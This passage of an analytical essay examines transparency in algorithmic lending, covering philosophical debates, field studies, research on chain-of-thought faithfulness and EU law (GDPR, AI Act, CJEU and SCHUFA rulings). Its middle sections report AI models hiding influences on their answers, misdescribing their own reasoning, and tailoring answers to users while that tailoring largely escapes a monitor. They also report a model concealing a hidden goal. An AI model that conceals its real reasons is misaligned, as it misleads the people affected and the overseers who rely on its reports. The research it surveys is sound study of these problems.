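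A lender could easily make such statements checkable by running a web page on which applicants change their own figures and see the new result. The man could then find out for himself how much a missed payment affects the result at his income, and what result his sister would get, without reading any of the lender's code. So people can sometimes gain firsthand knowledge without disclosure, which often fails to provide it anyway.

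Checking the reasoning in an explanation doesn't show whether the decision was based on it. If the lender that secretly scores by postcode sent our applicant the scorecard, the subtraction would be correct and would match her refusal. She might feel she had seen the reason for herself, even though the scorecard played no part in the decision. She can verify by reasoning that certain figures lead to a certain score, but she needs a witness to know whether the lender used them, as in Plato's court, and if she has only the lender's explanation, the lender is her only witness.

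### Who controls the account

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, draw on Koivisto but shift the emphasis from how people learn something to who decides what they learn. They distinguish a logic of *disclosure* from a logic of *communication*. Under disclosure, an institution grants access to its documents, data or code, and then has to react to whatever others find. Under communication, the institution keeps the material to itself and describes it, choosing what to mention, to whom and with what slant. They accept that raw material is harder to use, but its advantage is that officials have had fewer chances to make it look better.

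The main example Busuioc and colleagues give from outside computing is the European Central Bank. Under pressure to become more open, the bank argued in an annual report that transparency also means "structuring that information in such a way that the public can understand it". This is sound advice on how to inform people, and the mortgage experiments support it. But Busuioc and colleagues object that the bank used the argument to resist releasing the raw information. Without that information, anyone who doubted the bank's account of a decision had nothing to compare it with.

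Explanation methods for AI models give the models' owners similar freedom. LIME and SHAP can give different explanations of the same decision, and even one method can pick out different factors when another developer applies it. The second lender could truthfully tell the refused man about his missed payments or about his income. It would presumably mention the payments if its treatment of low earners was likely to embarrass it. Busuioc and colleagues also cite research in which a model's owners manipulated its explanations to hide biases from outside auditors.

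They answer the objection that ordinary people cannot read code by saying that others read it on the public's behalf. Journalists, academics, lawyers and campaign groups can act as "fire alarms", alerting parliaments and regulators when something is wrong, and can check the explanations that institutions give. When a model is secret, these outsiders have to reconstruct it from its outputs, which takes longer and leaves them guessing at the cause of any disparity they find.

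A Dutch scandal shows what can happen when even the officials have no access. The tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When victims challenged the decisions, they were told that officials could not see the algorithm's inputs, and some officials reportedly justified a decision by saying that the algorithm had made it. The Netherlands Court of Auditors has since reported that ministries that outsource their algorithms know little about them and refer questions about quality to the supplier.

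The benefits case shows how an explanation can fail to meet Fricker's condition. A citizen asks an official, the official asks the supplier, and nobody the citizen can reach has firsthand knowledge. The case does not show that disclosure works better than explanation, because the families received neither.

Busuioc and colleagues probably understate how much control an institution keeps when it discloses. It can choose the format and hide important material among less important material. But once the material is public, others can publish a different reading of it. Busuioc and colleagues conclude that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

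### What happened when experts explained AI decisions

These arguments do not show how people behave when they have to explain a decision they did not make. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *'Let Me Explain'*, compared three organisations in which an AI tool had taken over decisions from human experts, who still had to present the results to clients. The researchers observed the work for roughly 380 days and interviewed experts and clients.

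A large German bank had used a tool to decide on loans since 2017. For each rejection, the tool gave the loan consultant a page of reasons. Consultants often found the reasons baffling, as when it cited an "unstable financial situation" for someone with a good income and no debts. They also feared that customers would stop needing them. So they kept the screen turned away from customers and made up reasons from their own experience. One consultant called it convenient to blame inflation or a new income threshold, asking, "How should the customer know?"

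In one meeting, the consultant blamed the customer's credit history. The customer found this strange and mentioned having no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be an entry the customer did not know about, and the customer gave in, saying "Mhm, okay, weird." The customer set aside relevant firsthand knowledge for an explanation from someone who had not made the decision, which is almost exactly the reversal that Koivisto describes.

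The other two cases went differently. At a plant-breeding company, machines had taken over the work of seed sorters, who used to judge seed by eye and by touch. At first the sorters also invented reasons, and said the machines had sorted by colour whether or not they had. The managers who shipped the seed needed to know which country each batch would suit, and kept asking for more explanation. The sorters began to study the machines' images, then showed them to the managers and explained the patterns, initially when a problem came up and later in weekly meetings. The managers came to rely on the sorters more than before. Encouraged by this, the sorters ran small projects to relate what they saw in the images to how the plants grew, and trained the managers to read the images themselves.

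Recruiters at a consumer goods company had never had much authority over the senior managers they served, so they welcomed a tool's personality scores as objective facts. The managers soon wanted to know what the scores meant, and one asked whether 59 was good or bad. The recruiters spent four months redesigning the reports with the developers, and decided which current employees each candidate should be compared with. Managers then used the reports to choose interview questions and settle doubts about candidates, and the recruiters' own choices now looked like the output of a neutral machine.

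Mayer and colleagues studied whether clients accepted the decisions, not whether they understood them. Both the sorters and the recruiters gained authority, but only the sorters taught their clients to examine the evidence, becoming what Jäger calls Socratic authorities. The recruiters gained influence partly by hiding how much judgement had gone into the reports. People's growing trust in an institution's explanations therefore does not show that they have learned anything.

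The study covered only three organisations, so it can't establish causes. The most plausible cause it suggests for better explanations is repeated contact. The seed and recruitment managers could return the following week with another question, whereas bank customers met a consultant once or a few times over several years and took their business elsewhere if they were unhappy. The loan applicant is in the same position as the bank customers, and nothing in her dealings with the lender would force it to improve its explanations.

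### Depending on the explainer or on the specialist

In *Beyond Transparency*, the Oxford political theorist Zeynep Pamuk asks who gains power when governments explain their algorithms. She accepts that a correct counterfactual explanation helps people get what they want. But the explanation does not show why the decision was reasonable or whether the procedure is reliable, so recipients cannot scrutinise it and can only decide whether to act on it. Pamuk concludes that they take the explanation on authority, and that they gain the power to reach their goals by giving the state more power over how they live.

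Pamuk imagines extending the software that some American authorities use to estimate whether a child is at risk, so that it also tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Whoever chose these changes over others would have shaped the family's life. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh calls such arrangements "empowering subjection", and Pamuk replies that this is still subjection.

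This worry is stronger when the stakes are high and the alternatives are few. A borrower can ignore one lender's advice and try another, which parents cannot do with the state. Human social workers also tell parents what to change, as Pamuk acknowledges, but parents can question them and argue their own case. Her objection would be much weaker if people could test a counterfactual or ask for the reasons behind it.

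Pamuk is no more satisfied with what she calls transparency, by which she means disclosure of technical details along with methods such as LIME. Laypeople, and often officials, cannot interpret this material, so governments hire specialists, frequently from the companies that built the systems. These specialists decide what to translate and how to simplify it, and they can mislead the public without being accountable to it. Pamuk grants that disclosure may still help citizens contest decisions, especially compared with total secrecy, but she thinks specialists gain the most from it.

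This is a serious problem for the idea of fire alarms. If the only people who can read a welfare algorithm work for its supplier, publishing it only adds another interested party whose word the public has to take. Disclosure protects people only if some readers are independent of the institution and of each other, so that one can expose another's mistake.

Pamuk herself proposes that governments justify whole systems. They would defend the decision to set up a system, what they designed it to optimise, how well it does so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. In one of her cases, an American policy announced in March 2025, the State Department uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. The press reported 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half. A student might learn from a counterfactual which post led to the loss of her visa,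 and from disclosure which phrases the tool looks for. To justify the system, the government would have to defend treating such phrases as evidence of support for terrorism.

People can debate a justification of this kind without technical training, which is an advantage over both alternatives. But it is also the government's account of itself. Citizens could argue about whether the stated purpose is good, and would still need someone with access to the tool to find out whether it serves that purpose.

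### Which form of the claim survives

Explanation does not generally put secondhand knowledge above firsthand. If a lender publishes its scorecard and also sends each applicant a letter explaining its decision, applicants can still examine the scorecard themselves. If the lender publishes only a neural network that a refused applicant cannot read, a clear explanation may be the best way for her to reason about the refusal herself.

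The claim that survives is that replacing access to a program with explanations gives the lender more control over what applicants can learn. Most applicants lose no firsthand knowledge when a lender withdraws its program, because they had none, but they lose the chance to consult an outsider who has read it. Before, an applicant who doubted the lender's letter could turn to a consumer group that had read the program and could contradict the lender. Afterwards, she has to rely on the lender, whose decision is in question, or on outsiders who have inferred how the program works from its outputs.

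This version doesn't depend on unmediated seeing, so Koivisto's own criticism of transparency doesn't refute it. It is weaker, though, the more an applicant can check for herself. The bank customer who claimed to have no outstanding debts didn't need to see inside the bank's model to challenge the consultant, because a copy of the credit file would have shown whether the entry existed.

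## AI systems that explain themselves

A language model can explain its own output in the same fluent prose it uses for everything else. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring program with a language model that reads each application. Before it refuses our applicant, the model writes that her debt payments take 45 percent of her income, that she has paid late once, and that the risk is therefore too high. She may take this explanation as a record of how the model reached its decision, but whether it is depends on how the model produced it.

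### Reasoning before and after the answer

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It calculates each one from all the text so far, including its own words. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought.

A model's chain of thought can be part of its computation. If the model writes down a partial result and then adds another number to it, the addition uses the written figure, much as a person uses scratch paper. In that case, the chain is an incomplete record of the computation, because the calculation behind each word happens inside the network and isn't written down.

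A chain of reasoning can also justify an answer that the network had already reached. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites experiments on models' internal activity in which some models reached their final answers early but kept writing out reasoning. An explanation that a user asks for after getting an answer cannot have helped produce that answer.

Every sentence in a model's chain of reasoning can be true and the chain can still omit part of what decided the case. The lender's model might base its decision on the debt figure it wrote down and also on the applicant's postcode, which it never mentions. The applicant would then be misled about what decided her case, and she could not discover this from the wording.

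### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of a calculation with the calculation itself, by tracing *features* inside the model. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that goes with something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9.

The model used parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

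The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had traced a different one in the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

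Other models also add in ways schools don't teach. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* studies three mid-sized language models that represent numbers as points on a helix and appear to add them by a version of the clock method. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a module that splits a sum into smaller calculations of remainders. For 6 + 8, it separately computes that the result has a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and 4 when divided by 5 or 10.

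Claude was asked about its reasoning after it had answered, so the example does not show that chains of thought written before an answer are false. Anthropic's researchers also examined some of those, and found that how well they matched the model's internal activity varied from one problem to the next. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal activity, which included features for the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to that answer.

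The explanation about carrying the 1 is a valid argument that 36 + 59 = 95, but it misdescribes what the model did. This hardly matters for a sum, but the refused applicant needs to know the actual reason for the model's output.

### Tests with planted hints

Tracing a model's features takes hours of work even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Chen and colleagues used a quicker test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts their results and repeats the test on other models. It works as follows:

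1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, for instance a remark that an expert favours option C.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, assume that the hint made the difference.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed chain is not necessarily complete. In a further experiment, training rewarded models for exploiting hints, and they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

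Young tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that the language model he used as a judge applied a broader standard. Classifying the same chains with a different method, which began with a keyword search, raised one model's score from 68.3 to 98.9 percent. The studies all found that models often omit an influence, but they do not establish a fixed rate for any model.

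Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4 percent of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 percent of those stating that the model had chosen the same answer before. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hints, compared with only 28.6 percent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers. If the lender withholds the model's reasoning and sends the applicant only the conclusion, she may miss the more informative part.

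*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the written steps may all have contributed to the answer even if, as in any summary, something was left out. This is a fair point about what the tests measure, since an omission doesn't make the rest of the chain false. But the applicant still needs to know about an omitted factor if it would have changed the decision.

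The more reliably a model's chain of thought mentions the factors that influence its decisions, the stronger the evidence that a factor it leaves out had no influence. Suppose that a postcode influences 300 of a lender's 1,000 decisions, and that the model mentions the postcode only in those cases. If it mentions the postcode in 70 percent of them, 790 decisions have chains that don't mention it, and the postcode influenced 90 of these, or 11 percent. An applicant whose chain doesn't mention her postcode can then lower her estimate of the chance that it counted from 30 to 11 percent. If the model mentions the postcode in only 25 percent of the cases it influences, her estimate falls only to 24 percent. If her chain does mention the postcode, she can conclude under the same assumption that it counted.

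### Newer measurements

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including the large DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, using clues about a user's preferences instead of exam hints. In one scenario, a model gives its view of a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and also receives material that shows whether the user is liberal or conservative. Some clues were in the user's message, and others were in material returned by a software tool, such as a set of emails. Some stated the preference outright, and others implied it.

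Between 43 and 58 percent of answers took the side the user would prefer, depending on how the clue arrived. Some might have done so anyway, although the researchers excluded cases in which the model had committed to a position without any clue. They then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is more than mentioning the clue. All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the preference. They also stated it less often when the clue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

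Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helps to detect such influence. They had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, score transcripts for signs of tailoring. When it could see the reasoning, it gave the higher score to the answer that followed a clue in about 72 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Seeing the reasoning added at most two percentage points to this result, and had no detectable effect when the clue had come through a tool. A weaker monitor benefited slightly more. Most of what the monitors detected was therefore already visible in the answer and its context.

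Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured fidelity without planting anything. They worked out which earlier steps each step of a chain logically needs, and then how much the model relied on the earlier text when it wrote that step. This reliance splits into two parts:

D = D₁ + D₂

D₂ measures how much a new step relies on the steps that logically support it, and D₁ measures how much it relies on anything else in the chain. The fraction D₁/D measures how unfaithful the chain is. Suppose one step in the lender's model's chain mentions the applicant's neighbourhood, and a later step concludes that the risk is too high and gives only her debts as the reason. If the earlier step made that conclusion more likely, its effect counts towards D₁.

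Models tended to be less certain of final answers that relied on more than the stated support. But Liu and colleagues found only a weak and inconsistent link between this unfaithfulness and wrong answers. A lender therefore cannot cite its model's accuracy as evidence that the model's stated reasons are the real ones.

Better models do not necessarily give more revealing reasons either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative to monitors than its predecessor's, and calls for checks beyond reading that reasoning.

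### Whether a self-description is testimony

If the applicant believes the model's account of why she was refused because the model gave it, she is treating it as testimony. Philosophers usually expect people who testify to know what they are talking about and to be accountable to others for what they say.

Claude's account of its addition was false, and it fails the test of knowledge. The model seems to have repeated the textbook method because people usually give that explanation. It would probably have written the same words whatever its network had done, so even a true account would have been little evidence that it knew how it had added. The square root example is more favourable, since the steps it described did correspond to the model's internal activity. But a reader who has only the two texts cannot tell which one matches what the model did.

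The fluency of an explanation does not help a reader decide whether it is correct. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), language models tuned computer systems and explained their choices. When the models could observe little of what determined the result, their actions often succeeded while their explanations named the wrong cause. When they could observe more, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. The explanations were equally coherent in both settings. The experiments show that a model can do something well and explain it badly, but they covered only two kinds of task, and the explanations were about the computer systems, not the models' own workings.

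Accountability is even harder to find. The German bank consultants who made up reasons for refusals were poor witnesses too, but customers could have complained about them and the bank could have disciplined them. A model can answer follow-up questions and apologise for a mistake, but it generates those replies in the same way as the original explanation, and it has no job or reputation to lose. Its developer can retrain it, but that doesn't make it answerable for what it has already written. The lender can be answerable, however. If it signs a letter containing the model's explanation, the lender is testifying, and it ought to have checked the explanation first.

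Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine reach a similar division of labour in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, so even a very accurate system does not deserve the standing of an expert whose word people ought to accept over their own judgement. They allow that a person who has properly made an AI system part of her own work can form a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be an expert and an authority. On this account, a loan officer who has learned when the model is reliable could form such a hybrid with it.

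The best argument against requiring AI systems to explain themselves faithfully is that people defer to authorities in order to get things right. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) contrasts theories on which an authority must hold beliefs and be able to give reasons with *functionalist* theories, on which it only has to be better placed than the hearer to provide reliable knowledge. A functionalist can ask why a source that is right more often should lose its authority because it lacks a human kind of understanding. Requiring faithful self-explanations would also disqualify many human experts, who often misdescribe how they reached a judgement. Authority is also relative to the hearer, so a model could be an authority for the applicant without being one for an engineer.

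This is a strong argument for deferring to a model on subjects where it has a good record, but not for deferring to its account of itself. A functionalist has to ask how reliable a source is on the particular question, and Claude got the sum right but misdescribed how it had done it. The hint tests are the closest thing to a record of how accurately models describe themselves, and their results are mixed. So a functionalist who defers to a model about repayment risk still has no reason to defer to its explanation of why it refused this applicant.

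People may still defer to it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible reasoning encourages people to treat a system as human-like and intellectually superior, in a way that calculators and clocks do not. If so, the applicant's impression that the model knows its own reasons comes partly from the format, and she should not count it as evidence that the reasons are true.

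### Checking a self-description

An outsider can test a model's self-description by changing the inputs, as in the search for a counterfactual explanation. The lender's model attributed the refusal to debt, so a tester could lower the debt figure in the applicant's file, then restore it and change the postcode. She would need to run each version several times, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If lower debts usually lead to acceptance and a new postcode makes no difference, the results support the stated reason, although the method finds only influences that somebody thinks to test.

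Researchers can also test a chain of thought by changing it. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same when an important step is missing or wrong, the model probably did not need that step. Lanham and colleagues found that these changes affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

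Internal measurements can test steps that the model never wrote down. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answered "Austin", and Anthropic's researchers found that features for Texas were active. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If Claude had explained that it first identified the state, this experiment would have supported that explanation. Anthropic also reports that a model its researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but that its features revealed it. The company warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some findings may be artifacts of the tools. Failing to find a stated step is therefore weaker evidence than a successful experiment on one.

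Once a self-description passes such tests, the tester no longer has to take it on trust. She used it as a hypothesis to decide what to check, and her belief now rests on what happened when she changed the file or the features. An applicant who can't run the tests herself still has to take someone's word, but she is now relying on a person who has evidence and can be held accountable for what they say.

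AI models can also explain other models by reading their weights, as in the experiments by Goworek and colleagues. These reports need checking too, because a model can sound confident without evidence. When the team scrambled the weights of game-playing networks, DeepSeek V4 Pro still named the game as Pac-Man in seven cases out of eight, with a median stated confidence of 80 percent. A report is much more useful if people can run it. AI models wrote programs from the Breakout network's weights, for example, and the researchers could compare these programs with the network move by move without having to trust the models that wrote them.

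## What European law asks for

Legislators and judges have to choose among these notions, because a lender that must be "transparent" needs to know what to hand over. If our applicant's lender operated in the European Union, two laws would matter to her: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, adopted in 2024. Some of their rules give the recipient *sight* of a system or its data, to examine directly, while others give only an *account* written by the company. The recipient may be the applicant, a firm that uses the system, or a public authority.

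### "Meaningful information" in the GDPR

The GDPR covers personal data whatever the technology, so it applies to a lender's simple scorecard as much as to a neural network. Article 12 requires organisations to inform people in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". The word "intelligible" describes the lender's letter, not its scoring program, so a lender with an opaque network can comply with Article 12 by writing clearly.

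Article 15 lets the applicant ask for a copy of her own data, which may list a debt she has already repaid. She can ask only for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the scoring. The regulation guarantees this information "at least" for decisions under Article 22, which rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In most such cases she can also state her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

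Lawyers argued for years about whether this information includes the reasons for a particular refusal. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not legally binding. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) traces the idea of a "right to explanation" to Goodman and Flaxman, who suggested that the articles on information and on contesting decisions together imply one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that people were entitled only to general information about how a system works, which a company could write before deciding anyone's case.

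Others doubted that the right would help people much. Edwards and Veale warned of an "illusion of a legal right", since companies might avoid consequences for poor automated decisions by sending people an explanation, even one useless for challenging the result. Bayamlıoğlu started from the right to contest a decision and judged explanations by how much they help people do so. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, later reasoned in much the same way.

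### A refusal over ten euros a month

The CJEU settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her anything more.

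CK had received a score and a statement that the company had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". She could not work out from this which facts had counted against her. The information also seemed to be wrong, because it suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her because the assessment found it too poor for a payment of ten euros.

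An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the law. The company added nothing to what it had told CK, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that it had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company would have to provide. His list was long:

- the personal data used for each factor;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
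- the value CK had received on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires a company to disclose this much about its scoring system, and in particular whether CK must be able to verify that the decision was really based on the information she was given.

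### What the judges required instead

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result. A company cannot satisfy this right just by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges derived this from the purpose of the right, because people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it.

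The judges thus make the conclusion of the argument about disclosure a legal rule. A lender that sent our applicant ten million weights would have disclosed everything and still be in breach. The scorecard is a harder case because it is also a formula, but it is short enough for her to work through in a minute, and the judges reject only the bare communication of a *complex* formula. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), omits the word "complex", but it does not bind the court. A lender that sent her the scorecard with her own figures filled in would probably comply.

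Instead of giving the formula, the company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The person must at least be able to understand which of their data the company used. That minimum is low by the four tests of understanding, since someone can know that a lender looked at their debts and address without knowing what would have changed the outcome. The judges also say that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which is better because it states the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

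The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must describe the procedure the company really used. CK was entitled to an explanation of why the real assessment differed from the favourable one she had been shown. A company also cannot withhold an explanation on the grounds that its system is too complicated. This is difficult for a lender that uses a large network, because a surrogate model may match the network's outputs without matching its procedure. The lender could run the applicant's file with lower debts and report the result truthfully, but if the law requires an explanation of the procedure itself, the lender might have to use a simpler model.

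The Vienna court had asked who checks whether an explanation is faithful, and the CJEU did not adopt the expert's solution. It said that people can check their personal data under another part of Article 15, but it did not say that they must be able to check the explanation. CK could therefore verify her date of birth and address but still have to take the company's word for how it used them.

The ruling on trade secrets helps only partly. A company that considers the information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. So a judge or regulator may see a formula while CK gets a description of it. The Vienna court had also asked whether they should verify that the company's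 information is accurate, but the CJEU describes their task as deciding how much to pass on. A company that claims no secret and sends a plausible letter does not trigger this procedure. Data protection authorities have a general power to demand whatever information they need, which would let them compare the letter with the system if they have the staff and a reason to look.

### The German credit score cases

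The biggest test so far concerns SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. It had long refused to reveal its methods, and a regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), noted that German case law since 2014 had treated its algorithm and the weighting of its data as trade secrets. Customers refused by a bank also had a problem of proof, because the bank blamed the score and SCHUFA said the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score largely determines whether someone gets a contract. A refused customer still had to prove that the score had played this role, without access to the bank's files.

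In 2023, SCHUFA sent four claimants letters with their stored data, the scores it had given to companies, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of their credit history. The claimants wanted to know how these ratings produced the scores. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ruled against SCHUFA in their cases in October 2025, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice set those rulings aside on 21 October 2026 and sent the cases back.

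*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA won its appeals, but the court rejected much of its argument. When a score was decisive in a refusal, SCHUFA must tell the person what rating each type of data received and how much each rating counted relative to the others. It cannot withhold this information simply by calling its method a secret. The person learns more than she would from a counterfactual, because she can use the relative weights to reason about changes that nobody has calculated for her. She still learns less than she would from the formula. Our applicant might learn that her debts counted more heavily than her late payment, but not that she was five points short.

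The judges also made it easier to prove that a score caused a refusal. Hubrig (2026) explains in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that courts will presume this if SCHUFA sends a company a score and a refusal promptly follows. Hubrig welcomes this presumption but calls the rest of the ruling a fatal change of course. People can demand the fuller explanation only after a score has led to the refusal of a loan or a flat, so they have no right to use it to examine the scoring before it harms them.

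This criticism is fair when it comes to public control. Our applicant would get her explanation, since the lender has already refused her, but a consumer group wanting to study the scoring in advance would get nothing. However, the phrase "at least in those cases" in Article 15 leaves room for a wider duty. In an Austrian dispute over a mail-order customer's credit rating, which gesetzefinden.at (2026) documents, the lower court likewise held that the duty to explain depends on whether Article 22 applies.

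Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, raises a different objection to the same limit. The right not to be subject to automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender may escape these duties by having an employee genuinely review each score. However, the SCHUFA cases show that review by an employee who nearly always follows the score may not be enough.

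### What the AI Act gives to firms and to the people they judge

Gyevnar and colleagues point out that the AI Act applies to a technology rather than a kind of data. It would cover a trained network but probably not a scorecard written by people. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban.

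The Act's list of definitions does not include transparency, but recital 27 describes it. Systems should allow appropriate traceability and explainability, people should know when they are dealing with AI, users should be told a system's limits, and those affected by it should be told their rights. The recital does not require anyone to show the system to outsiders. In the terms used here, it describes explainability, along with some information that people must be given.

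Under Article 13, the *provider* that develops a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the *deployer* that uses it to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and how people should oversee it. A bank that buys a scoring model should therefore learn what a score of 20 means and when to distrust it, but not necessarily how the model arrives at that score. This requirement is close to interpretability in NIST's sense. The loan applicant receives nothing under Article 13, and if the bank built the model itself, the instructions stay within the bank.

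Article 86 of the AI Act gives a loan applicant her own right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a loan officer looks at the score and then decides.

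The wording may still give her less than CK won. A lender could reply that the score was the main ground for refusal and that an officer confirmed it, which would describe the system's role without explaining the score. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated decisions.

National courts have started to ask how far Article 86 goes. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian case in which a phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he invoked Article 86 against its automatic calculation of fees. Phone bills are not an obvious fit for the Act's list of high-risk systems. EU Law Radar reproduces a question from another case, C-245/25, in which the referring court asked whether an expert satisfies the right to an explanation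 by verifying the result from professional experience. If so, the applicant would learn that a competent person agreed with the refusal, but not the reasons for it.

### The postponement of 2026

In July 2026 the EU delayed many of the high-risk duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow national authorities.

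Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Its effect before December 2027 is unclear because the amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that until those rules apply, there is no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover.

Existing systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts them from Article 86 as well as Article 13. A private lender that started using a network in 2026 could refuse applicants for years without owing them an explanation under the Act, though it would still owe them one under the GDPR if the network made the decision alone. Courts will probably have to decide whether monthly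 retraining counts as a significant change of design. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Which criticisms of the draft still hold

Busuioc and colleagues criticised the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act for replacing disclosure with explanation, informing only a limited group of users, and extending secrecy. The final Act and the GDPR set out who can inspect a system and who receives an explanation, as follows.

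| Rule | Recipient | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15, right to a copy | The person affected | Sight of her own data |
| GDPR Article 15, "logic involved" | The person affected | An account of how the system used her data |
| GDPR Article 58 | Data protection authorities | Sight of whatever they need for their work |
| AI Act Article 13 | Firms that use the system | An account of what it does and where it fails |
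| AI Act Article 86 | The person affected | An account of its role in the decision |
| AI Act Article 74 | Market surveillance authorities | Sight of documents and training data, and of source code as a last resort |

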